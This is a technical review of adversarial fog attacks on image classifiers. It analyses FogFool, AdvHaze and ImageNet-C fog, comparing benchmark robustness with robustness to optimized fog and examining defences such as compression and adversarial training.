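FogFool is a white-box attack. It starts with a random six-octave Perlin field, which becomes the fog mask *C*, with values from 0 to 1. The attack then repeats this loop 20 times:

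1. Whiten the mask: *F* = 0.8 *C* + 0.2.
2. Blend it with the clear picture *x*: *x*′ = 0.6 *F* + 0.4 *x*.
3. Run the classifier on *x*′ and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every entry of *C*.
4. Divide the gradient by its average size and add it to a running total, as in AdvHaze.
5. Move every entry of *C* by 1/255, up or down according to the sign of its total, and clip it to the range from 0 to 1.
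6. Smooth the mask with a Gaussian filter whose standard deviation is 0.7 pixels.

Putting steps 1 and 2 together gives

*x*′ = 0.4 *x* + 0.48 *C* + 0.12.

The picture keeps 40% of its contrast everywhere, the same share as in the mildest ImageNet-C fog, whose blend has the same constant-transmission form.

In step 3, the attacker uses the gradient to update the mask directly and never adjusts the arrows that generated the Perlin noise. Perlin noise therefore determines only where the search begins, and after that each pixel of the mask can change independently. In the paper's notation, the mask also has separate red, green and blue values, and nothing in the loop keeps them equal. The FBM attack by Kaufmann and colleagues adjusts the arrows instead.

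### How far can the fog move?

*Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations* sets no explicit limit on pixel changes, but the attack's settings imply one. Twenty steps of 1/255 can move an entry of the mask by at most 20/255. The picture contains 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 of the mask, so a pixel can move by at most

0.6 × 0.8 × 20/255 = 9.6/255

from its value under the random starting fog. (The smoothing also blurs that starting fog a little, whatever the classifier does. Strictly, the limit applies to the difference from random fog blurred in the same way.)

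This is almost the same limit as the 10 steps that Gao and colleagues allowed the noise attacks in their comparison with AdvHaze. The random fog can vary by 0.48 × 255, or 122 steps, between its darkest and brightest points, so the optimization can change the fog by at most about 8% of that range. The fog banks stay where the random draw put them, and the attacker adds a faint pattern on top.

The smoothing limits how fine that pattern can be. A single pass with a standard deviation of 0.7 pixels blurs only slightly, but the attack smooths after every step, so a change made in the first step is filtered 20 times. This is equivalent to one pass with a standard deviation of 3.1 pixels. The table shows what remains of a pattern of light and dark stripes if the attacker adds the same pattern at all 20 steps.

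| Width of each stripe | Largest change in the picture, out of 255 |
|---|---|
| 1 pixel | 0.1 |
| 2 pixels | 0.6 |
| 4 pixels | 3.4 |
| 8 pixels | 7.9 |
| 16 pixels | 9.6 |

Blurring almost eliminates pixel-by-pixel noise, but the attacker can still add soft mottling with patches about four pixels across or larger. FogFool ignores the blur when it computes each step, so the blur then removes part of that step. AdvHaze avoids this by including the blur in its gradient.

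*Defense Against Adversarial Cloud Attack on Remote Sensing Salient Object Detection* describes an earlier attack on aerial images that explicitly combines cloud with added noise. The attack tunes the exposure and an additive perturbation together while keeping the picture close to a cloudy one. It targets a network that marks the most noticeable object in a scene. Ma and colleagues criticize the resulting clouds for containing unnatural noise. FogFool's pattern is smoother, but it is also added to a cloud that the attacker did not choose.

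### Success with and without optimization

FogFool attacked eight classifiers on UCM and NWPU, again excluding NWPU's "cloud" class. Its average untargeted success rate was 96.79% on UCM and 99.96% on NWPU. Ordinary PGD, which adds no fog, reached 99.77% and 99.97%. Fog therefore gives no advantage when the attacker has the classifier's gradients, although the paper's abstract suggests one.

When the attacker aimed for a particular wrong class, the average success rate on UCM was 97.67%, slightly higher than without a target. Every targeted success is also a misclassification, so a perfect untargeted search would do at least as well, and the actual search must have missed some fogs that would have worked.

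The most informative test used random Perlin fog, without optimization. The team blended the fog into the images at strengths from 0 to 0.9 and measured accuracy. Most classifiers kept more than 90% of their clean accuracy at strengths up to 0.6, but accuracy fell sharply above that. The team therefore used 0.6 in the attack, as the thickest fog that leaves scenes recognizable.

For most of the classifiers, random fog of this density causes errors on roughly a tenth of the pictures or fewer. Adjusting the fog by at most 9.6 steps raises that to nearly all of the pictures, so almost all the white-box success comes from the faint added pattern.

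The fog may still help the pattern work, even if it doesn't mislead the classifier by itself. It has cut the scene's contrast to 40%, so a pattern of 9.6 steps is as strong relative to the scene as one of 24 steps would be in a clear picture. The fog may also push pictures closer to a wrong class, so that a smaller pattern is enough.

### Fooling classifiers the attacker didn't use

FogFool's results look more distinctive in transfer tests. The team optimized fog against three classifiers at once (ResNet50, DenseNet121 and MobileNetV2) and tested it on five others. The closest competing attack was TI-FGSM, from *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (2019). TI-FGSM uses no fog and instead optimizes noise that still works when the image shifts by a few pixels, which amounts to smoothing the gradient with a small filter before each step.

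| Average success on the five other classifiers | UCM | NWPU |
|---|---|---|
| Noise with momentum | 35.08% | 57.10% |
| Noise with smoothed gradients (TI-FGSM) | 50.60% | 76.25% |
| FogFool | 51.58% | 83.74% |

Smoothing without fog accounts for 15.5 points of FogFool's 16.5-point lead over the momentum attack on UCM, and for 19 points of its 27-point lead on NWPU. This split is rough because *Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations* does not state how much the noise attacks could change an image, and larger changes usually transfer better.

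Much of FogFool's remaining lead comes from AlexNet, the oldest of the five classifiers. On UCM, FogFool fools AlexNet on 44.2% of pictures, compared with 19.4% for TI-FGSM. Without AlexNet, TI-FGSM leads on UCM by 58.4% to 53.4%, and FogFool's lead on NWPU shrinks from 7.5 points to 2.8.

AlexNet was the easiest target in Ma and colleagues' transfer tests on NWPU, with an average of 79%, but this may be because it classifies foggy images poorly even when the fog isn't optimized. Most classifiers reportedly keep 90% of their accuracy in random fog, but AlexNet could be an exception. Subtracting each classifier's errors in unoptimized fog would settle this, and the team already has the data.

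### Compression and smoothing as defences

A defender can process a picture before classifying it to try to remove an attacker's pattern. FogFool tests two such methods on UCM: JPEG compression at quality 50, and total variation minimization (TVM), which discards half the pixels at random and rebuilds the picture from the rest, favouring smooth areas.

On ResNet50, JPEG compression reduced FogFool's success rate from 96.6% to 30.1%. AutoAttack, a strong combination of pixel attacks, fell to 28.1% and PGD to 21.6%. The team presents this as evidence of resilience, but FogFool's lead over AutoAttack is only two points. FogFool's large drop also suggests that banks of fog weren't causing most of the errors, since JPEG compression leaves them in place.

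The TVM result is better evidence for the fog. On DenseNet121, FogFool kept a success rate of 68.3%, while AutoAttack fell to 22.8% and PGD to 23.8%. Soft patches should survive smoothing better than fine noise. Yan and colleagues similarly found that three common smoothing filters gave no protection against their patterns on ImageNet, although some denoising methods helped on CIFAR-10's small images.

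TVM's smoothing may also help explain the 68.3%. TVM removes faint detail, and the scene itself is faint in a foggy picture that has lost 60% of its contrast. Applying both defences to unoptimized fog would show how many of the errors come from smoothing, but the published comparison covers only attacked pictures.

Ma and colleagues also tested JPEG compression on UCM at the same quality and got the opposite ranking. Compression did very little to weaken pixel noise built up over repeated updates, and they suggest that it weakens patterns such as clouds more. Given the number and size of the updates, their noise could change a pixel by at most about 6 steps. It's hard to say why the results differ without knowing the limits used in the FogFool tests, but FogFool's advantage under compression does not look dependable.

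### Which controls would separate fog from pattern?

The missing comparison is FogFool without fog. Three additional runs, each with the same 20 updates and repeated smoothing, would go a long way:

- Add the pattern to the clear picture, again limited to 9.6 steps. If success and transfer stay about the same, the fog contributes little.
- Replace the random fog with a uniform grey veil that leaves the same 40% of contrast. This would show whether the shape of the fog matters or only the loss of contrast.
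- Keep the fog but let the attacker adjust only the Perlin arrows in the coarse octaves. Every change would then be a rearrangement of fog, and any success would belong to the fog.

The third run would not need the smoothing, since coarse Perlin noise is already smooth. It would also make FogFool similar to the attack by Ma and colleagues, which adjusts 58 numbers and cannot fit a pattern to individual pixels. That attack's high success rate is the best reason to expect that rearranged cloud can fool aerial classifiers without an added pattern, but some of its success may come from thicker clouds, which its search can also choose.

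### Attention maps and low frequencies

Both papers explain their attacks with Grad-CAM, which draws a heat map of the regions that contributed most to a prediction. In a clear picture of an aeroplane, the map highlights the aeroplane, but after the attack it highlights the surroundings, even though a person can still see the aeroplane plainly.

Such maps describe the error better than they explain it, because a classifier that changes its answer from "airplane" to another class will naturally draw support from other parts of the picture, whatever caused the change. Comparing them with maps for unoptimized fog and ordinary pixel noise would show whether the shift is specific to optimized fog. The published maps also cover only a few examples.

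*Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations* also makes a numerical argument about transfer, by comparing how an attack changes the internal features of the three source classifiers and the five targets. The comparison uses centered kernel alignment, a similarity score from 0 to 1. FogFool had the highest average, at 0.394 on UCM and 0.449 on NWPU, while the best noise attack scored 0.394 and 0.382.

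The measured change is between the clear picture and the foggy one, so it includes the effect of ordinary fog, which may well be similar in all classifiers. The similarity scores also do not closely match the transfer results. On NWPU, FogFool's lead in transfer is largest on AlexNet, where its similarity score is lower than that of several noise attacks. On UCM, its score is highest of all on EfficientNet-B0, yet all seven noise attacks transfer better to that classifier.

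The team's broader explanation is that fog is a low-frequency pattern, which varies slowly across the picture, and that different classifiers are all sensitive to such patterns. The repeated smoothing does make FogFool's changes fairly coarse. But random fog is just as smooth and does little harm, so smoothness alone can't explain the errors and at most explains why they transfer between classifiers.

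Research on low-frequency attacks without fog partly supports this idea. *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (2018) reports that a random low-frequency change to an image is much more likely to fool a classifier than a random change not limited to low frequencies. *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (2019) found that restricting an attack to low frequencies improved transfer to classifiers with built-in defences, but brought no significant benefit against undefended ones, which include all of FogFool's targets.

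The earlier experiments with Perlin noise also gave mixed results. Co and colleagues found that, on ordinary classifiers, Perlin patterns with more and thinner bands tended to cause more errors, while Gabor noise tended to cause more errors when its bands were wider. The kind of pattern therefore appears to matter as well as its scale.

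## Do models that cope with benchmark fog cope with optimized fog?

Models that cope with benchmark fog do not cope with optimized fog on aerial pictures. Most of the classifiers that FogFool attacked kept over 90% of their accuracy in random Perlin fog, but the attack then fooled them on nearly every picture. The answer is harder to determine for ordinary photographs, because the scores in benchmark fog and in optimized fog come from separate experiments with different classes, strengths and definitions of success. The two kinds of fog can also differ in form.

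### One formula for every fog

All the generators described so far, except the CycleGAN, fit the scattering formula *H* = *I t* + *A*(1 − *t*). They differ in whether the airlight, the transmission, or both vary across the picture.

| Fog | Airlight *A* | Transmission *t* | Depth | Contrast kept | Finest detail | Source of the numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | Noise field | Same everywhere | No | 25–40% | Single pixels, very faint | Chance |
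| Foggy Cityscapes | One value | Falls with distance | Yes | 55% at 10 m, 9% at 40 m (densest version) | Outlines of objects | Fixed for each density |
| Fog attack, Kang and colleagues | Noise field | Same everywhere | No | Perhaps 67% down to 3% | Single pixels, faint | Gradient |
| Ozdag and colleagues | One value | Falls with distance | Yes | Less with distance | Outlines of objects | Trying a few combinations |
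| AdvHaze, two numbers | One value | Falls with distance | Yes | Less with distance | Outlines of objects | Gradient |
| AdvHaze, maps | Smooth map | Distance and a smooth map | Yes | Varies by place and distance | Depends on the blur | Gradient |
| Cloud attack, Ma and colleagues | One colour | Perlin noise | No | At least 35% | 64 cells across the picture | Search using outputs |
| FogFool | Perlin noise plus a tuned pattern | 0.4 everywhere | No | 40% | About 4 pixels | Chance, then gradient |

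The row for the Fog attack assumes that it blends its noise field into the photograph as ImageNet-C does, which is likely but unconfirmed.

Varying the airlight and varying the transmission do different things to a picture. If *t* stays fixed and the airlight at a pixel changes from *A*₁ to *A*₂, the pixel changes by

(1 − *t*)(*A*₂ − *A*₁).

The photograph *I* has dropped out. Optimized fog of this kind is the random foggy picture plus a pattern, and the same pattern would shift the pixels of any other photograph by the same amounts. If the airlight stays fixed and the transmission changes from *t*₁ to *t*₂, the pixel changes by

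(*t*₂ − *t*₁)(*I* − *A*),

which does depend on the photograph. Take a dog with a dark eye of brightness 0.2 and a pale muzzle of brightness 0.8. At a transmission of 0.25, raising the airlight by 0.2 brightens both by 0.15, so the difference between them survives. With an airlight of 0.9, lowering the transmission from 0.5 to 0.25 brightens the eye by 0.175 and the muzzle by only 0.025, so the eye fades into the muzzle.

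Only the second kind of fog can hide one part of the dog more than another, and ImageNet-C has none of it. A good ImageNet-C fog score is evidence that a network copes with low contrast and an added grey pattern, but at best indirect evidence of how it handles patches of dense fog.

### Average fog, unlucky fog and optimized fog

Even a single generator gives three different accuracies. For a given picture, let *p* be the share of random fogs that fool the classifier.

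- Average accuracy is the mean of 1 − *p* over all pictures, which is what ImageNet-C estimates.
- Worst-of-*k* accuracy is the mean of (1 − *p*)^*k*. The tester draws *k* fogs per picture and counts the picture as correct only if the classifier gets all *k* right.
- Optimized accuracy is the share of pictures that the classifier still gets right after an attacker has searched for a damaging fog.

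With enough draws, the second would approach what a perfect search finds, but the number needed can be impractically large. In the earlier toy example with 255 coarse random numbers, getting even halfway to the attacker's total by luck would take more than 10⁴⁵ draws.

Suppose random fog always fools a classifier on 40 pictures out of 100 and fools it once in 20 draws on another 20. On the last 40, a damaging fog exists but turns up only once in 10⁴⁵ draws. The average accuracy is 59%. Accuracy on the worst of 100 draws is 40%, as it is on the worst of a billion, but a perfect search would reduce it to 0%. A tester who sees worst-of-*k* accuracy level off might wrongly conclude that the remaining pictures are safe.

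The gap between random and guided search closes when an attack has few parameters to choose. Co and colleagues' Perlin noise patterns had only four, and trying 1,000 random settings per photograph worked as well as their guided search.

Kaufmann and colleagues measured the gap between random and optimized effects most clearly for attacks with many parameters, though not for fog. They ran their eight main attacks on 1,000 test images, both with the parameters left at random starting values and with the parameters optimized. For snow, almost all the harm came from the optimization. ResNet-50 classified 75.2% of the clear images correctly, 74.8% under random snow and 3.1% under optimized snow. ConvNeXt-V2-tiny, a newer network, scored 82.1%, 81.4% and 0.6%.

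Kaleidoscope's random coloured polygons, by contrast, cut ResNet-50's accuracy to 6.3% even without optimization, and optimizing them only lowered it to 4.3%. Fog probably lies between the two, since ImageNet-C's random fog already lowers ResNet-50's accuracy by about 30 percentage points.

They report 74.1% accuracy under the worst of 1,000 random draws and 7.2% under the gradient search, but they don't name the network. It can hardly be ResNet-50, whose accuracy falls to about 55% under a single random draw of the same attacks, and more draws can only lower that.

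### What a fog score of 15.8 means

Kang and colleagues summarize a network's performance in optimized fog as its UAR, or unforeseen attack robustness:

UAR = 100 × (sum of the network's accuracies at six fog strengths) / (sum of the six ATA values).

ATA, or adversarial training accuracy, is the best accuracy reached at a given attack strength by networks trained against the same attack. A UAR of 100 therefore means that a network does as well in optimized fog as networks trained on it. Dividing by ATA adjusts for some attacks being harder to withstand than others.

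Both sums have six terms, so the score converts easily to an average accuracy. The fog ATA values average 74.9%, and

average accuracy = UAR × 0.749.

An ordinary ResNet-50 has a fog UAR of 15.8, so it gets about 12% of pictures right. A ResNet-50 trained with AugMix, a method that mixes randomly altered copies of each picture, has a fog UAR of 28.6 and gets about 21% right.

The average doesn't show how accuracy varies with fog strength. ResNet-50's accuracies at the six strengths add up to about 71 percentage points, which could mean about 12% at every strength, or 71% at the weakest and zero at the other five. A difference in UAR between two ordinary networks could therefore come mostly from the thinnest fog.

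The same UAR also corresponds to different accuracies for different attacks. The ATA values for the L-infinity pixel attack average only 60.5%, so a UAR of 20 means 15% accuracy in fog but 12% under pixel noise. ResNet-50's UAR against that pixel attack is 2.7, or less than 2% accuracy. At the strengths tested, ResNet-50 handles optimized fog better than optimized noise, but it still misclassifies most of the foggy pictures.

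### Two fog scores for the same networks

The next table puts the fog UARs beside published ImageNet-C fog scores. In both cases nobody had trained the networks on attacked images.

The ImageNet-C score is a network's error in fog as a percentage of AlexNet's, so lower is better. Hendrycks and Dietterich give AlexNet's average error in fog as 81.9%, so the scores can be converted back into accuracies. The scores for SqueezeNet, a very small network, and ResNet-18, a shallower relative of ResNet-50, come from the earlier version of their paper. The others come from *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020), which compares ways to make classifiers cope with unfamiliar pictures.

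| Network | ImageNet-C fog score | Accuracy in benchmark fog | Fog UAR | Average accuracy in optimized fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet | 97 | 21% | 20.1 | 15% |
| ResNet-18 | 78 | 36% | 20.3 | 15% |
| ResNet-50 | 66 | 46% | 15.8 | 12% |
| ResNet-50, Stylized ImageNet | 65 | 47% | 16.2 | 12% |
| ResNet-50, AugMix | 65 | 47% | 28.6 | 21% |
| ResNet-50, Patch Gaussian | – | – | 23.9 | 18% |
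| ResNeXt-101 | 60 | 51% | 14.1 | 11% |
| ResNeXt-101, a billion extra pictures | 42 | 66% | 26.2 | 20% |

Stylized ImageNet consists of photographs repainted in the styles of other images, and training on it should make a network rely less on texture. Patch Gaussian adds random noise to a patch of each training picture. *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation* (2019), which introduced the method, reports the best overall ImageNet-C result of its time.

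Subtracting one accuracy column from the other probably understates the real drop, because Kang and colleagues used fewer classes and targeted attacks, both of which make a network look better in optimized fog. The order of the networks within each column is more informative than the difference between columns.

Those orders barely agree. Their rank correlation is 0.04 across the seven networks with both scores, on a scale where 1 means identical orders, 0 means unrelated orders and −1 means reversed orders.

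The ranking of the four networks with ordinary training nearly reverses between benchmark fog and optimized fog. ResNeXt-101 is the best in benchmark fog and the worst in optimized fog. SqueezeNet is by far the worst in benchmark fog, but it beats both ResNet-50 and ResNeXt-101 in optimized fog. The larger networks are better classifiers in general, which explains only part of their lead in benchmark fog. Hendrycks and Dietterich also publish a relative error score that subtracts each network's errors on clear pictures, and for fog it still falls from 98 for SqueezeNet to 89 for ResNet-18 and 79 for ResNet-50.

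Kang and colleagues noticed that SqueezeNet and ResNet-18 also do oddly well under norm-bounded pixel attacks. Across the same seven networks, the fog UARs agree better with the UARs for the L2 pixel attack (rank correlation 0.61) than with results on benchmark fog. This fits the suspicion that a faint pixel pattern accounts for much of optimized fog's effect. Seven networks are too few to establish this, though, and a correlation among ordinary networks does not show what training against L2 noise would do.

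### Does better training help in both fogs?

Changing the training rather than the architecture gives more encouraging results. When the network is first trained on a billion extra Instagram pictures with noisy labels, then trained further on ImageNet, its accuracy rises from 51% to 66% in benchmark fog and from 11% to 20% in optimized fog.

The second gain may be partly an artefact of the search. Orhan (2019), in *Robustness properties of Facebook's ResNeXt WSL models*, attacked the same pair of networks with pixel noise. Ten steps of PGD left the ordinary ResNeXt-101 with 0% accuracy and the one trained with extra data with 34.4%. After 50 steps, the second figure was 0.1%, so the extra data had made damaging noise slower to find but had not eliminated it. An adversarially trained network in the same test fell only from 55.7% to 47.9%.

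Kang and colleagues used 200 steps for fog, so this problem is less likely to affect their result. But they tested the effect of the number of steps on their own ResNet-50s, not on this network.

AugMix is the more interesting case because it uses no extra photographs. It puts each training picture through several random chains of simple alterations, such as rotations, and blends the results. An extra loss term encourages similar predictions for the original picture and two altered copies. *AugMix* (2019) leaves out changes of contrast and brightness because these might overlap with ImageNet-C. The network was therefore trained on nothing much like fog, yet it has the highest fog UAR in the table.

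AugMix's measured benefit in benchmark fog differs between papers. *The Many Faces of Robustness* reports that it improves ResNet-50's fog score by one point, from 66 to 65 (lower is better), while *AugMix* reports an improvement from 75 to 67. The ordinary ResNet-50s in the two papers have the same error on clear pictures, 23.9%, so the nine-point difference between their fog scores must come from details of the training or testing code. Differences of a point or two between papers therefore mean very little.

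Within *AugMix*, the order is AugMix, Stylized ImageNet, then ordinary training, the same as in optimized fog. The sizes of the gains don't match. Stylized ImageNet improves the benchmark score by six points, nearly as much as AugMix, but adds only 0.4 to the fog UAR. (The Stylized network that Kang and colleagues attacked beats an ordinary ResNet-50 on clear pictures, while those in the benchmark comparisons do worse, so they are probably not the same network.)

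Patch noise shows the opposite pattern. *AugMix* tested Patch Uniform, a close relative of Patch Gaussian, and found that it left the benchmark fog result unchanged at 75. Against optimized fog, Patch Gaussian raises the UAR from 15.8 to 23.9. A developer who compared these methods only on ImageNet-C fog could discard the one that helps more against an attacker.

Kaufmann and colleagues found a similar mismatch for their eight main attacks. The table leaves out their adversarially trained networks. The ImageNet-C score here is the average over all 15 corruptions.

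| ResNet-50 training | ImageNet-C score | Accuracy, random versions | Accuracy, optimized versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.7 | 55.2% | 1.6% |
| AugMix | 65.7 | 59.1% | 3.5% |
| DeepAugment | 61.1 | 60.2% | 3.0% |
| Mixup | 69.2 | 59.9% | 4.8% |

DeepAugment, which distorts training pictures by passing them through a damaged image-processing network, performs best on ImageNet-C and the random versions. Mixup, which blends pairs of training pictures, performs best on the optimized versions. All three methods beat ordinary training in every column, so benchmark progress has some value here. But the gains shrink from four or five points on random damage to between one and three on optimized damage, and the networks still fail on at least 95% of pictures.

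### Is a smooth pattern enough by itself?

When only the airlight varies, optimized fog is random fog plus a mostly smooth pattern. Dabouei, Soleymani and colleagues (2020), in *SmoothFool*, tested what such a pattern can do to a clear picture. Their attack works like this:

1. Find a very small ordinary change that makes the classifier err, and compute the direction in which the picture crosses into the wrong class.
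2. Blur that direction with a Gaussian filter.
3. Scale the blurred pattern until the picture should cross the boundary, treating the boundary as flat.
4. If the classifier still gives the right answer, repeat from the new picture.

Pixel values must stay between black and white. Clipping each pixel separately would put sharp edges back into the pattern, so a further step spreads each correction smoothly over neighbouring pixels.

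On ImageNet photographs, the attack fooled both test networks every time with filter standard deviations of up to 19.3 pixels. A filter that wide halves the strength of light and dark bands about 50 pixels wide and leaves almost nothing of bands 10 pixels wide. Broad patches, of the size that the first few passes of the diamond-square algorithm control, can therefore fool a classifier without any faint pixel pattern.

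That only partly removes one reason to doubt the Fog attack, because SmoothFool is less constrained than fog. It can make its pattern as strong as necessary and change red, green and blue separately. On CIFAR-10's tiny images, a filter about as wide as the whole image still fooled the classifiers half the time. At that width the pattern is almost a constant shift of each colour, like a tint, which grey fog cannot produce. The effect also varied widely between classes. With an even wider filter, one network misclassified 52% of birds but only 6.5% of cars.

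Smooth changes also have to be larger to fool a network. The directions that fool it most easily are full of fine detail, so blurring them removes most of their effect. With a filter of only 2 pixels, the smooth changes were about twice as large as the smallest ordinary ones on ImageNet and about eight times as large on CIFAR-10.

Smoothness makes the attacker's job harder and does not in itself make a pattern harmful, but smooth attack patterns work better on networks they were not made for. When Dabouei and colleagues limited the change to 16 steps out of 255 and tested patterns made for VGG16 on ResNet-101, the success rate rose from 12.6% without blurring to 20.7% with a 10-pixel filter. Against a CIFAR-10 network trained on PGD noise, an ordinary repeated noise attack succeeded on 21.0% of pictures and a smooth one on 72.8%, though neither used any knowledge of the defence. Training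 a network to ignore fine noise apparently does not protect it from broad patterns.

### Patchy fog against uniform fog

AdvHaze nearly always succeeds with a density map but hardly ever with one density for the whole picture. Unevenness alone, without optimization, could explain some of that difference. Oshasha, Djungu and colleagues (2025), in *EDCST*, compared randomly generated uniform and uneven fog. They trained one network to recognize ten kinds of object in pictures, half of them foggy, then measured its accuracy in several fogs. It classified 84.4% of clear pictures correctly.

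Their fog uses the scattering formula without depth. Uniform fog has one scattering coefficient, and patchy fog multiplies that coefficient by a random smooth pattern, so transmission varies across the image only in patchy fog. The transmissions below follow from their density formula.

| Fog intensity | Transmission, uniform fog | Accuracy, uniform | Accuracy, patchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.80 | 80.0% | 71.8% |
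| 40% | 0.53 | 81.7% | 68.3% |
| 60% | 0.31 | 78.8% | 63.1% |
| 80% | 0.17 | 74.2% | 57.9% |

The lightest patchy fog did more harm than the thickest uniform fog. Patchy fog lets more light through than uniform fog of the same average density, because the thin patches gain more light than the thick ones lose. At the highest intensity, a picture with half its area clear and the other half under double density would have an average transmission of 0.51, three times that of uniform fog. The extra harm therefore can't come from blocking more light overall. More likely, dense patches hide the parts of an object that the network relies on.

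The exact figures are open to doubt. Accuracy rose when uniform fog thickened from 20% to 40%, so differences of a couple of points may be noise. The network trained on uniform fog from the start but on patchy fog only from halfway through, although fog that adapted to the scene was introduced even later and did less harm. Oshasha and colleagues also don't give the strength of the random pattern, and a stronger one would make the thick patches nearly opaque.

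Even so, unevenness lowered this network's score by 8 to 16 points. In AdvHaze, replacing two numbers with maps raised the attack's success rate on ImageNet by about 90 points. The networks and pictures differ, but random unevenness would have to be several times more damaging in AdvHaze to account for most of that increase.

### Newer networks

Kaufmann and colleagues found that several newer classifiers generally do better against optimized damage. ConvNeXt-V2-large averaged 19.2% accuracy across the eight main attacks and DINOv2 averaged 27.7%, compared with 1.6% for ResNet-50. Those eight attacks do not include fog. DINOv2's figure may also be too high, because its apparent resistance to pixel noise disappeared under a stronger search.

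In more recent fog experiments, Oshasha and colleagues used only random fog. The 2026 FogFool experiments used both random and optimized fog, but on aerial pictures and mostly on older architectures. Neither set of experiments compares a current photograph classifier's accuracy in benchmark fog with its accuracy in optimized fog.

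## Does training against other perturbations protect against fog?

In one large experiment on ImageNet photographs, training against pixel noise did little to protect networks against optimized fog, although it helped with most other kinds of optimized damage. Such training can also make a network perform worse in benchmark fog, but the evidence for this comes mostly from the tiny pictures of CIFAR-10.

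Both findings concern adversarial training, which attacks each training image using the network's current weights and then trains the network on the attacked version.

### Training against pixel attacks

Kang and colleagues trained 48 networks on 100 ImageNet classes. They trained each network against one of eight attacks, then tested it against the others. During training they chose each attack's size at random up to a limit, so a typical training attack was weaker than the limit.

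The networks trained against L-infinity and L2 attacks matter most here because they are the usual defences. Kang and colleagues scored them on six attacks not used in their training: Fog, Snow, Gabor, JPEG, Elastic and an L1 attack, which limits the sum of all the pixel changes. The last column of the table gives the mean of the six UARs. A score of 100 would match networks trained against those six attacks.

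| Trained against | Limit | Clean pictures correct | UAR, training attack | Mean UAR, six other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 86.7% | – | 14.0 |
| L-infinity | 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| L-infinity | 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| L-infinity | 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| L2 | 600 | 84.7% | 71.6 | 40.0 |
| L2 | 2,400 | 76.8% | 88.5 | 50.7 |
| L2 | 4,800 | 68.3% | 87.7 | 50.5 |

L2 training at a limit of 2,400 gives the best mean, 50.7, up from 14.0. The scores rise substantially for every attack except Fog.

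This exception is hard to see in the mean. If the fog score stayed near 15.8, the score of an ordinary ResNet-50 in a separate comparison by Kang and colleagues, then the other five scores must have risen from about 14 to about 58 on average. If the fog score had also risen to about 58, the mean would have been about 58 instead of 51, so a complete failure to improve on fog lowers the mean by only seven points.

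Raising the perturbation limit in L-infinity training from 4 to 16 improves the score against the L-infinity attack from 72.1 to 89.1 but lowers the mean for the other attacks from 42.3 to 37.5. Kang and colleagues suggest that the network fits the attack it trains on and becomes less robust to the others. They recommended Fog as a test partly because fog scores had a low correlation with scores against norm-bounded pixel attacks, so a developer can't estimate one from the other.

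The L2-trained network's loss of accuracy on clean pictures doesn't explain its poor fog result. The ATA values for fog average 74.9%, so a network that kept its full 76.8% clean accuracy at all six fog strengths would have a fog UAR of about 102, well above what the L2-trained network scored.

The size of the changes is a more plausible explanation, but it does not account for why L2 training helped against Snow. An L2 limit of 2,400, spread evenly over a 224 by 224 pixel colour photograph, is about 6 brightness steps per colour value, and both fog and snowflakes change pixels by far more than that. The more relevant difference may be that snowflakes are small and have sharp edges, while fog is broad and smooth.

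A UAR can also mask opposite changes at different attack strengths. One of the L2-trained networks seemed to resist the Elastic attack at small sizes but failed at large ones. Similarly, a gain in thin fog could cancel out a loss in thick fog.

### A clue about the faint pattern

The result for L2 training is some evidence that broad patches, rather than a faint pixel pattern, cause most of the errors in optimized fog. Training against small pixel changes is the standard defense against faint patterns, so if one caused most of the errors, the fog score should have risen along with the others.

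So for networks trained this way, the broad patches or the loss of contrast probably cause most of the errors. This fits the experiments by Dabouei and colleagues, in which smooth, broad patterns still easily fooled a network trained on PGD noise.

The same may not be true of ordinary networks. The attack follows the gradient to whatever weakness a network has, which could be fine detail in an ordinary network and broad patches in an adversarially trained one. OpenAI's summary of the work describes a related effect, in which an attack that is allowed large changes makes full use of them only against a strong defence. In its examples, the same attack distorts a photograph of an espresso maker more as the defence gets stronger. A test that freezes the fine random numbers should include both kinds of network, because their results may differ.

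### Benchmark fog can get harder

On CIFAR-10, training against other perturbations lowered accuracy in severe fog, even though the fog was random and involved no attacker. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) compared adversarial training with Gaussian augmentation, a simpler method that adds random noise to the training images. Both were tested on CIFAR-10-C, the small-image edition of ImageNet-C. Gaussian augmentation did better overall and adversarial training did better on every kind of blur, but both significantly lowered accuracy on severe fog and severe loss of contrast.

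*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin et al., 2019) tries to explain why adversarial training reduces accuracy on severe fog and contrast corruptions. To show how bad the problem can be, the paper cites the most severe contrast corruption, on which adversarial training reduces accuracy from 85.66% to 55.29%, so the network makes about three times as many errors.

Adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean pictures, and this loss has to be subtracted from the 30 points. In experiments by Kaufmann and colleagues on the same dataset, L-infinity training lowered clean accuracy from 95.8% to 86.5%. If the loss was similar for the network that Yin and colleagues describe, it accounts for about 9 of the 30 points, and the other 21 would be due to the low contrast.

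### The low-frequency explanation

Any picture is a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency waves form the broad patches of light and dark, and high-frequency waves form the fine detail. Yin and colleagues propose that noise training makes a network rely more on low frequencies, which fog and contrast changes disturb most.

A rough calculation shows why this might happen. Photographs have about the same contrast at every scale, but pixel noise has less contrast at larger scales because it averages out. The average of a 4 by 4 block of independent random values varies only a quarter as much as a single value. In ImageNet-C's most severe fog, the random numbers shrink by a factor of 1.96 on each pass, or 3.84 over two passes, so fog is weakest at fine scales. The table scales all three to a maximum of 10, in arbitrary units.

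| Size of detail | Photograph | Pixel noise | Fog pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 pixels | 10 | 0.2 | 10 |
| 16 pixels | 10 | 0.6 | 2.6 |
| 4 pixels | 10 | 2.5 | 0.7 |
| 1 pixel | 10 | 10 | 0.2 |

In noisy training images, the noise is about as strong as the image itself in the finest detail, but it barely affects the broad patches. A network trained on these images does best by relying on the broad patches and largely ignoring the fine detail. This is a disadvantage in fog, because the fog pattern is strongest in the broad patches. An ordinary network can still use the fine detail, where the fog adds almost nothing.

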